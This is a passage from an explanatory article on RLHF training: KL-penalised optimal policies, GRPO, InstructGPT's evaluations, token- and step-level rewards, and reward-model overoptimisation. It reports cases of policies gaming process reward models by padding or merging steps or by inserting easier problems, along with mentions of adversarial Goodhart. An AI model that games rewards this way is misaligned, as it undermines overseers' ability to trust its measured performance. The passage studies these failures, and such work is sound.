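Put this in place of r(y) in the sum. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves

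β ln Z − β Σ π(y) ln( π(y) / π*(y) )

The first part doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second part is the KL divergence of π from π*, which is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. So the best possible policy is π* itself. (The rearranged formula for r(y) is also the starting point of direct preference optimisation, a later method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.)

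The two responses to the moon-landing request can also illustrate what β does. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and the reward model scores the explanation 2 and the list of further requests 1.

| β | Factor by which the odds of the explanation rise | Its probability under the best policy | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.2 | 55% | 0.005 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.11 |
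| 0.5 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.995% | 0.69 |
| 0.02 | 5 × 10²¹ | practically 100% | 0.69 |

At β = 1, the best policy writes the explanation 73% of the time, the same as the share of labelers the Bradley-Terry model predicts would prefer it. A smaller β pushes the policy's share toward 100%. At InstructGPT's value of 0.02, a one-point advantage in reward raises the log-odds of writing the explanation by 50 nats. Even if the reference policy wrote the explanation only once in a billion attempts, the best policy would write it almost every time.

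This lets small errors in the reward model change the policy a lot. Suppose the reward model overrates one of two equally good responses by 0.1. Its predicted chance that a labeler prefers that response rises only from 50% to 52.5%. But with β = 0.02, the best policy multiplies the odds of that response over the other by e^5, or about 150.

The arbitrary zero point of the scores does not affect the optimal policy π*, because a constant added to every score for the same prompt cancels out.

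InstructGPT's training probably stopped well short of this optimum. It ran for about 4,000 updates, and a policy can't learn to favour a kind of response it never samples. So how far the policy moves depends on the learning rate and the length of training as well as on β. The penalty still mattered, as labelers gave the best ratings to policies trained with β of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor ratings to those trained with β = 0 or β = 2.

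### Optimisers after PPO

The value function is an extra network to store and train. OpenAI limited the additional memory and computation by pairing a 6-billion-parameter value function with the 175-billion-parameter policy. In systems that train reasoning models (language models that work through a problem at length before answering), the value function is commonly about as large as the policy, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). Many developers of these models now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a 2024 method that does not use a value function. *CRAFT* (2026), which applies GRPO to mobile-phone networks, calls it the "de facto choice" for training models to reason. Because both papers describe training for reasoning, they are weaker evidence about how companies train chat assistants on human preferences.

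In GRPO, the policy writes several responses to the same prompt. The advantage of each response is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four responses receive rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so their advantages are 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, regardless of how much it contributed to the reward. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates that doing without a separately trained value function cuts memory use by about half, and notes that such a function can also lag behind an improving policy.

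The rest of GRPO is mostly the same as PPO. As *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out, both use the same probability ratio and clipping, and the same kind of KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. GRPO usually puts the penalty directly into the loss, while InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward. GRPO also depends as much as PPO does on the source of its rewards.

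When the scores come from a reward model, dividing by the standard deviation can amplify noise. Four responses with scores of 1.01, 1, 1 and 0.99 get the same advantages as the four above, although differences of a hundredth of a point may be just noise. If all four responses get the same score, there is nothing to learn from them.

Some researchers have also dropped the KL penalty. *Hindsight-Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) follows work from 2025 in leaving it out, on the grounds that it hardly affects performance. That finding may not apply to InstructGPT, where OpenAI included the penalty to stop the policy from over-optimising against an imperfect reward model.

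### How InstructGPT compared with GPT-3

OpenAI's main test used prompts from customers it had excluded from the training data. Labelers said which model's response they preferred and rated each response from 1 to 7. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, with a margin of error of 3 points.

Because GPT-3 may need a carefully built prompt to do well, the researchers also tested it with a prefix of worked examples. Two of them each spent an hour looking for the best prefix, and the winner was chosen by reward model score. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT 71 ± 4% of the time. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT also beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so size made less difference than training.

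The test prompts might have favoured InstructGPT too, because customers had written them for earlier versions of it. But the results were similar on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. They were also similar when the second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, judged the outputs.

InstructGPT also won 78% of comparisons against a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned on FLAN, and 79% against one fine-tuned on T0. FLAN and T0 are public collections of language tasks phrased as instructions. Each version had trained on about a million examples, but both did slightly worse than the model trained on OpenAI's 13,000 demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that public collections favour tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and short factual questions, which made up only about 18% of customers' requests.

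InstructGPT still made basic mistakes. When it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, its answer treated the premise as true and offered several theories. It also gave tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Ouyang and colleagues think its greatest limitation may be that it usually follows instructions even when the result could cause harm. One would expect this, because its training put helpfulness first.

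### What reinforcement learning added to supervised fine-tuning

Comparisons between InstructGPT and GPT-3 combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. To separate these effects, Ouyang and colleagues compared every model with a 175-billion-parameter model that had only supervised fine-tuning. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to this baseline 73.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing (a petaflop/s-day is one day at a thousand trillion operations per second), compared with 4.9 for supervised fine-tuning and 3,640 for GPT-3's original training.

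This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. InstructGPT benefited from labelers' rankings for 33,000 prompts, while the baseline had only the demonstrations. The baseline also differed slightly from the model used as InstructGPT's starting point and reference policy. It went through the demonstrations 16 times, while that model went through them twice, with some pretraining text mixed in. OpenAI chose the baseline's final version by reward-model score but InstructGPT's by labelers' ratings, which may have given InstructGPT a small advantage in a test that labelers judged.

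The gains look quite different from one measure to another. OpenAI published these figures with the announcement of InstructGPT, combining models of all sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | InstructGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22% | 21% | 41% |
| Responses with invented facts, when the prompt contains all the information needed | 41% | 8% | 17% |
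| Responses suitable for a customer assistant | 81% | 88% | 90% |

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Trained models, not people, marked the answers. Reinforcement learning appears to have produced almost all of the improvement in answers that were both true and informative. Among the largest models, 25% of GPT-3's answers met this standard, compared with 27% of the supervised model's and 69% of InstructGPT's. The supervised model did give true answers more often than GPT-3 (52% compared with 28%), but most of its answers were not both true and informative. The smallest InstructGPT gave true answers slightly less often than GPT-3 of the same size.

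InstructGPT invented facts more often than the supervised model did. The paper's headline result is that InstructGPT did so in 21% of responses to tasks such as summarising a given text, about half GPT-3's 41%. But the supervised model's rate was only 8%, so reinforcement learning at least doubled it, even if InstructGPT's rate was the 17% given in the table. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks for a shopping list based on a recipe that gives almost no quantities. The labeler's demonstration just lists the ingredients. InstructGPT's list looks more useful because it includes "1 pound ground beef" and "8 ounces diced mushrooms", but neither quantity is in the recipe. A reward model trained to put helpfulness first could easily score such a list too highly, though OpenAI didn't test this explanation.

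The reduction in toxicity came mostly from supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI had the models continue passages from the public RealToxicityPrompts dataset, then measured the toxicity of the results with both labelers and an automatic classifier. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. On the classifier's scale from 0 to 1, the largest GPT-3 averaged 0.233, the supervised model 0.199 and InstructGPT 0.196. Labelers found the supervised model the least toxic but liked its continuations least, perhaps because they were very short. Without the instruction, InstructGPT was no less toxic than GPT-3. When the models were told to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT's score rose to 0.400, well above GPT-3's 0.285.

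Neither stage reduced bias on the two tests that OpenAI used. Each test uses sentences that differ only in a detail such as a pronoun ("he had completed the repair" or "she had completed the repair") and measures whether the model assigns them equal probability. InstructGPT preferred some sentences over others about as strongly as GPT-3 did, and more strongly when told to be respectful. Without that instruction, the supervised model had stronger preferences than either. Any strong preference for one sentence counts as bias on these tests, whether or not it matches a stereotype, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that their trained models mainly became more certain of their choices.

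## Why training needs a learned source of dense feedback

In principle, a labeler could replace the reward model by scoring each response for PPO as the policy generates it. Christiano and colleagues noted in 2017 that some earlier systems worked this way and learned only while a human trainer was giving feedback. They considered this too expensive for their own agents, but the case against it is less obvious for InstructGPT.

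### How many responses people would have to score

Labelers ranked four to nine responses for each of 33,207 training prompts, so they read between about 133,000 and 299,000 responses. One run of reinforcement learning produced 256,000 responses. If OpenAI had wanted only one policy and known the right settings in advance, scoring every response from that run by hand would have taken roughly as much reading as building the reward model's training set.

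But OpenAI trained many policies. Ouyang and colleagues report results for six: three model sizes, each trained with and without the pretraining term. They also tested longer training with three more runs of the smallest model, each twice as long. These nine runs needed about 3.1 million scores, 10 to 23 times the number of responses that people had ranked. The total for all runs was higher, because the researchers also tried different learning rates, batch sizes and values of β and γ.

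The paper doesn't give the labelers' pay or their time per response. The table assumes one minute per response, $15 an hour, and 40 labelers working eight hours a day.

| | Scores needed | Labeler hours | Cost | Working days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One run | 256,000 | 4,300 | $64,000 | 13 |
| Nine runs | 3.1 million | 51,000 | $770,000 | 160 |

A large company could afford this, but the delay would be harder to accept. PPO can't start a new batch until all 512 responses in the previous one have been scored, so training would stop for about 13 minutes in each of 500 rounds, and again whenever the labelers went home. Many runs also fail, and labelers would have spent time scoring their responses. Without the pretraining term, for example, every run of the two smaller models above a certain learning rate diverged (training broke down).

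Ziegler and colleagues ran into a mild version of this delay in 2019. In some experiments they collected labels during training, and PPO paused whenever the labels fell behind schedule, even though the system needed only tens of thousands of labels for 2 million responses.

### What a learned score gains and what it risks

When a person scores a response directly for PPO, the score is useful for only one run, because the next run produces different responses. A comparison used to train a reward model, however, affects every score the model later gives. OpenAI used the same reward model for policies of all sizes, and also to pick the best versions of the models it had fine-tuned on FLAN and T0.

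Ziegler and colleagues tested how well a policy can be trained with a limited number of labels. They replaced the human labelers with a classifier that rated how positive a text was, so the true reward was known. They trained one policy directly on the classifier's ratings of all 2 million responses. They trained others on reward models that had learned from the classifier's choices of the best of four continuations. With 20,000 to 60,000 choices, these policies performed nearly as well as the one trained directly on the ratings. This was an easy case, since the task was narrow and the classifier's choices always matched the true reward.

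A reward model also lets people judge by comparing outputs, which suits them, because it turns their comparisons into the numerical rewards that PPO requires. Training it on many comparisons can average out some of the disagreement between labelers, whereas with direct scores, one labeler's odd judgement would affect the policy directly.

This reuse also creates a risk. If the reward model overrates a type of response, it does so every time, and training makes the policy write more responses of that type. A labeler who overrates one response causes only one slightly wrong PPO update, and the next labeler will probably judge a similar response correctly. The reward model saves labeling work only by scoring responses that nobody has read, so the saving depends on the model generalising correctly. Collecting new labels during training reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it.

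### Two meanings of dense feedback

Dense feedback can mean that every response the policy samples gets a score or, as reinforcement learning researchers more often use the term, that every step or token within a response gets its own reward. InstructGPT's feedback is dense only in the first sense. *SCAR* (2025), which proposes a way to divide a response's score among its parts, calls the standard reward sparse because it arrives only at the end of the response.

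A 300-token response involves 300 choices but gets one score. A low score doesn't show whether the problem was the opening, a false claim in the middle or a rambling end.

*Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) notes that, apart from the KL penalty, the standard reward gives no relevant feedback on intermediate tokens. Training therefore relies on the value function to assign credit to individual tokens.

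Suppose the policy answers the moon-landing request with a sentence that starts well and then goes wrong. The predictions below are invented, and the example leaves out the KL penalty.

| Part of the response | Prediction before | Prediction after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "People went to the Moon" | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.4 |
| "in a rocket" | 0.9 | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| "and swam in a lake there." | 1.0 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
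| End of response (actual score 0.2) | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The lake accounts for most of the drop, although the reward model scored only the whole sentence. The changes add up to −0.3, the final score minus the first prediction. This always holds, so the value function can move credit around within a response but can't change the total.

The value function starts as a copy of the reward model, which helps if the reward model's ability to score finished responses carries over to unfinished ones. PPO then trains the value function to predict the reward model's scores, including the mistaken ones. If the reward model scores confident answers too highly, the value function will learn to credit the words that make an answer sound confident.

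*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives two reasons why such sparse rewards work so well in RLHF. First, the advantages spread the final reward over the earlier tokens in this way. Second, a human judgement of a complete response contains a lot of information, even though there is only one per response.

### Rewards for individual tokens

Some researchers want to assign credit to individual tokens more precisely than the value function does. *ARCA* (2026) surveys their methods, which differ mainly in where the token rewards come from.

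One approach learns token rewards from ordinary comparisons of whole responses, so nobody has to label individual tokens. Reinforced Token Optimization first trains a language model on comparisons by direct preference optimisation. It then uses the formula for the best policy π*, in which the reward equals β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this reward splits into one term per token:

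token reward = β ln( π*(token) / π_ref(token) )

The model trained on comparisons takes the place of π*, and PPO then trains a policy on the token rewards. If that model gives "lake" a probability of 0.01 where the reference policy gives it 0.04, and β is 0.1, the word gets a reward of 0.1 × ln 0.25, or about −0.14. But the comparisons only constrain the total reward for each response. No labeler indicated that "lake" was the problem, so how that total is divided among tokens depends on how the model generalises.

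Another approach divides up an existing reward. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) starts with a reward for each sentence and trains a small network alongside the policy to split that reward among its tokens. The shares always add up to the sentence's reward, and the reward model stays fixed.

SCAR divides a response's reward among its parts using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players according to their contributions. Suppose a reward model gives 0.6 to the first sentence of a response alone, 0.2 to the second alone, 1.0 to both together and 0 to an empty response. The first sentence adds 0.6 to an empty response and 0.8 to the second sentence, so its share is the average, 0.7. The second sentence adds 0.2 and 0.4, so its share is 0.3. This calculation needs scores for responses with parts missing, and a reward model trained on complete responses may score fragments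 inaccurately.

Dividing a score more precisely among the parts of an answer may help the policy learn faster, but it doesn't correct the score. If the reward model scores a false answer 1.0 when it should score it 0.2, a more precise division may help the policy learn more quickly to write false answers.

### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution, usually in mathematics. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it as a model that estimates the probability q that a step is correct, given the problem and the solution so far. The reward for the step can be ln q, which is about −0.11 if q is 0.9 and −4.6 if q is 0.01.

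These models need to learn to judge whether individual steps are right. People can label the steps, but this is expensive because they have to follow the whole argument. Some methods infer step rewards from whether the policy's solutions reach the correct final answer. *ScalePRM* (2025) generates training data by using more computation for verification, without human labels or known answers.

Step rewards can credit nine correct steps even when the tenth is wrong, which should make learning less noisy. ScalePRM reports that training with one of its process reward models produced better policies on competition mathematics than training with rewards based on the known answers. This result concerns the quality of the final policy, not how quickly it learned.

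Step rewards also create new ways to get a high score without solving the problem. ScalePRM describes three that appeared during training:

- The policy added a different, easier problem to its response. The reward model judged that problem instead and gave a perfect score, while accuracy on the test fell to almost zero.
- When 40% of the reward was the average score of the steps, the policy split simple operations into many tiny steps. With one wrong step out of five, 80% are correct. If each correct step becomes five, 20 out of 21 are correct, or 95%.
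- When each correct step earned 1 divided by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step, which earned 1 instead of a small fraction.

In the first case, the reward model made a mistake. The other two can happen even when the model scores every step correctly, because the fault lies in how the researchers combined the scores. The textbook's formula has a similar weakness if a policy adds up the rewards. Ten careful steps with q = 0.95 each total −0.51, while a one-step solution with q = 0.7 gets −0.36, even though each careful step is much more likely to be correct.

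*Stop Summation* (2025) proposes judging a solution by its worst step instead of the sum of its step rewards, so padding it with good steps doesn't help. But when the researchers compared each step with the average step reward of other responses to the same problem, solutions with more steps were penalized more, and the policy eventually wrote everything as one very long step. Adding rewards from an automatic check of the final answer helped, but in one run that included these checks and doubled the weight of the process rewards, both reward and accuracy collapsed at training step 365.

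The same thing can happen when researchers train a reward model with reinforcement learning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a generative reward model wrote critiques of responses and received a process reward for matching critiques written by people. When the reward counted how many of the human points the model covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. The researchers switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant points, but late in training the model began repeating identical critiques. Its process reward rose while its reward for reaching the right verdict fell. They then instructed the similarity-scoring model to check for repetition first.

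These are failures that researchers noticed, so they don't show how common such failures are. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) says that researchers have studied weaknesses in process reward models much less than those in models that score complete responses.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

Scoring every response helps the policy learn only if the scores differ enough. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this difference with reward variance, the average squared distance between a response's score and the policy's mean score for the same prompt. Unlike accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores, variance depends on how far apart they are.

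Suppose a policy gives four responses to the moon-landing request equal probability, and two reward models score them.

| Response | True quality | Reward model A | Reward model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear explanation | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.7 |
| The same explanation, padded | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.9 |
| One vague sentence | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| List of further requests | 0.0 | 0.49 | 0.0 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
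| Reward variance | | 0.000125 | 0.1325 |

Model A ranks all the responses correctly, but it scores the clear explanation only 0.015 above the average, so training makes that explanation more likely only slowly. Model B wrongly ranks the padded explanation above the clear one, but it clearly separates both from the two bad responses. If we train the simplest kind of policy, which has one adjustable number per response, without a KL penalty, the first updates improve true quality about 31 times as fast under model B as under model A. With enough training, though, model B leads to the padded explanation and model A to the clear one.

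Multiplying model A's scores by 30 would fix this if training could calculate the average effect of an update exactly. But real training estimates this effect from a limited number of samples, and multiplying the scores also multiplies the noise in the estimate. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that rescaling didn't change their results. A reward model can also have a wide range of scores overall but low variance for a particular policy, if most of that range separates responses the policy almost never writes.

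The researchers prove that the minimum time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows with the inverse cube root of the variance, so a variance a thousand times smaller raises that minimum about tenfold. This holds for both the gold reward and the score used in training. For a simplified kind of policy, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow, while training with one that gets almost every pair wrong can be fast if it scores one good response far above everything else.

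They tested the idea on Pythia, a small open language model with 2.8 billion parameters. An existing reward model supplied the gold reward, and they trained five new reward models on its choices, using different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the seven rewards they compared, all on the same overall scale.

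| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model trained on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Model trained on the dataset's responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed scores improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. There were only seven rewards, and the researchers had built one of them to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, so the negative correlation doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

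In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training on a learned reward model raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself for the first couple of passes. Ziegler and colleagues had also found that a reward model sometimes sped up early learning in their sentiment test. With longer training in Razin and colleagues' experiments, however, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell. More accurate reward models also tended to reach the same gold reward with less KL divergence.

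Reward variance depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues found this with four public reward models and several small Pythia and Llama policies. Best-of-n sampling, however, uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it. This difference may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicted best-of-n results much better than PPO results in Malik and colleagues' tests.

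High reward variance doesn't make up for poor accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B, one of the public reward models, had the highest reward variance for every policy, and its scores rose the most during training. But it was inaccurate, and the gold reward didn't rise with its scores.

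## What happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward

RM-Gemma-2B is an extreme case of a common pattern. Training optimises the reward model's score, so the gold reward rises only where the two agree. They usually agree fairly well at first, but less as training continues, because optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates.

### Why the highest scores contain so many mistakes

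A reward model's score can be treated as the response's true quality plus an error. Even if the errors average zero across the reference policy's responses, they average above zero among the top-scoring ones. A response can get a top score because it is excellent, or because it is mediocre and the reward model overrates it. If excellent responses are rare, many of the top scores will be overestimates. Best-of-n sampling picks the top score, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable, so both select for overestimates along with quality. This happens even if the policy has no information about the reward model's weaknesses.

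*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example of best-of-n sampling on the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Given 10 responses, a small reward model picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23. Given 100, it picked a confused sentence about a tornado, which it scored 0.90. A much larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement, scored the sponge at 0.48 and the tornado at −0.34.

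Reinforcement learning can favour a mistake far more strongly than this. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference policy writes a poor one 70% of the time, a good one 29% of the time and a strange one 1% of the time. The reward model correctly scores the poor response at 0 and the good one at 1, but it scores the strange one at 5 when its true value is 0. The formula derived earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty gives these results for different values of β.

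| β | Poor response | Good response | Strange response | Average score | Average true quality | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference policy | 70% | 29% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 5 | 65% | 33% | 3% | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 54% | 37% | 9% | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 24% | 27% | 50% | 2.76 | 0.27 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.3% | 1% | 99% | 4.95 | 0.01 | 4.48 |

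At β = 1, the formula multiplies the good response's probability by 2.7 and the strange response's by 148 before rescaling. The average score rises with each row of the table, but true quality peaks around β = 2 and then falls sharply.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect this problem. This reward model would correctly rank almost 99% of response pairs drawn from the reference policy, excluding pairs of equal quality. Its one mistake involves a response that the reference policy rarely produces but that training makes common.

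### Why independent noise only slows progress

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a 2018 paper, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished several ways this can happen, and Gao and colleagues apply these categories to reward models. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy reward is the gold reward plus noise unrelated to quality.

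Write X for the gold reward, Z for the noise and X̂ = X + Z for the proxy. If X and Z are independent and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the expected gold reward of a response with proxy score x̂ is

E[X | X̂ = x̂] = E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

Var is the variance. If quality and noise both have mean 0 and variance 1, the fraction at the end of the formula is 1/2, so a response with a score of 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the noise instead has variance 3, the fraction is 1/4 and the expected quality is 1. The formula is the standard one for predicting one normal variable from another. The slope of the prediction is the covariance of X and X̂ divided by the variance of X̂, and that covariance is Var(X) because the noise is independent of X.

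The fraction can be small but never negative, so under these assumptions a higher proxy score always means a higher expected gold reward, though the gain is smaller than the reward model predicts. If the noise depends on quality but the two variables stay jointly normal, the relation between proxy score and expected gold reward is still a straight line, which may slope up or down but can't rise and then fall.

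Something else must therefore cause the decline. Gao and colleagues think it is mainly extremal Goodhart, in which the relation between proxy and gold changes outside the range of the training data. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit. A policy that keeps lengthening its answers will eventually reach a point where longer is no longer better. The researchers had seen InstructGPT-style policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

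A reward model could also overvalue length within the range of its training data. If informative answers tend to be long, length correlates with quality, but padding an answer adds no information. Manheim and Garrabrant call this causal Goodhart, and its measured effect would look much like that of noise. Their remaining category, adversarial Goodhart, covers a policy that manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues didn't think their models were capable of that, and warned that their results may not carry over to models that are.

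### When rare errors are enormous

A KL penalty is supposed to help because a policy that stays close to the reference policy mostly writes the kinds of responses on which the reward model is reliable. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this reasoning can fail completely. Whether it fails depends on how fast the probability of an error falls as the error gets larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

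Suppose, for example, that errors in the reward model give the reference policy's responses a score above t with probability 1/t³. Scores above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has an average score about 15 points higher, with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats from the reference policy. Rarer responses with higher scores can produce the same gain with even less divergence. Scores above a million occur once in 10¹⁸ responses, and writing one such response in every 100,000 also adds about 15 points, with a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats.

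These policies are no better than the reference policy, since almost all their responses are the same as its responses. No penalty on KL divergence will rule them out, because they hardly diverge from the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist but not that training finds them, and they think that in practice both the score and the divergence would more likely grow.

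If scores follow a normal distribution instead, raising the average by g standard deviations requires a KL divergence of at least g²/2 nats, so a gain of 10 standard deviations requires at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors have light tails and are independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit, provided quality has no upper limit.

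To see which case applies, the researchers examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did a smaller Pythia model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. An automatic search for inputs with extreme scores found nothing worth exploiting, since a policy that wrote the best of these inputs 1% of the time would diverge by 13 nats and gain less than 0.03 points. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, so a few enormous scores may still exist.

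Light-tailed errors alone do not explain the decline in gold reward, and Kwa and colleagues' best guess is that the errors depend on quality. In a case they sketch, quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model scores responses exactly if their quality is below −1 or above 1, but adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of those in between. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails.

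Even so, responses that score above 1 have an average quality of 0.74, while those that score above 4 average 0.32. The average falls because a higher threshold leaves a larger share of overrated responses. Only about 3 responses in 100,000 really have a quality of 4 or more, while nearly 2% of all responses are middling ones that score above 4 because of an error.

### How Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the decline

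Stiennon and colleagues had already seen people's opinion of summaries fall while the reward model's scores rose. Measuring this relationship precisely takes a very large number of human judgements, because each point on the curve needs its own comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard in place of people. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labelled the one this model scored higher as the better response. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold-standard model.

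They plotted the gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The square root makes sense because a small change to a policy alters the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but alters the KL divergence in proportion to the square of that size. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reward rises almost linearly with d for much of training.

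Two short formulas fitted the gold reward:

best-of-n sampling: gold reward = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d (a − b ln d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. (Gao and colleagues call them α and β, but here β already means the strength of the KL penalty.) Roughly, a describes how much the policy gains at first, and b describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Gao and colleagues suggest that noise lowers a and that b mostly comes from extremal Goodhart.

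The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). For reinforcement learning, it is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gold reward is b times d. The table uses invented coefficients, with a = 1 for best-of-n sampling, a = 0.6 for reinforcement learning, and b = 0.2 for both.

| KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, reinforcement learning |
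| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 6.25 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 55 | out of reach | 1.48 (peak) |
| 400 | out of reach | 0.02 |

The divergence of best-of-n sampling is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching 6.25 nats takes about 1,400 responses per prompt and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000. At 400 nats, the policy in this example is about as good as it was before training, although its proxy score is higher than ever.

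The researchers chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 responses per prompt, or about 6 nats, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less well supported. They chose it because it extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, but it can't be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own scores.

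Reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach peak gold reward and to fall from it. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, which adds to the divergence. A limit of 10 nats therefore allows much less optimisation with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n sampling. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

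### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models did better, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. In reinforcement learning, a stayed almost the same for every size and only b shrank. Under the formula, even a small reduction in b has a large effect. With a = 0.6 as in the table, lowering b from 0.20 to 0.15 would move the peak from 55 nats to about 400 and double the gold reward there. The exact figures are unreliable because an exponential formula magnifies any error in the fit.

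More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686 on new comparisons, and repeating the same data made little difference, with four passes giving 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Weak evidence also suggested that two reward models with the same loss are equally robust to optimisation by best-of-n sampling, whether the low loss comes from size or from data.

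Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model noticeably faster. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. The larger policy gained less from optimisation, but it started from a higher level. They tested only two sizes, both small by later standards, so the result is weak evidence about the largest policies.

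The result for the KL penalty is probably the most surprising. The researchers trained policies with penalties of different strengths and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A penalty made the policy settle at some distance, but a policy without one had the same gold reward when it passed that distance, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. It also allowed a higher proxy reward at a given distance with no gain in gold reward, which widened the gap between them.

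OpenAI's labelers gave poor ratings to InstructGPT policies trained without a penalty. This does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues' result, because a policy without a penalty moves further in the same number of updates and may have gone past its peak. Bai and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001 and suspected that they could have left it out. However, Gao and colleagues caution that their result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings.

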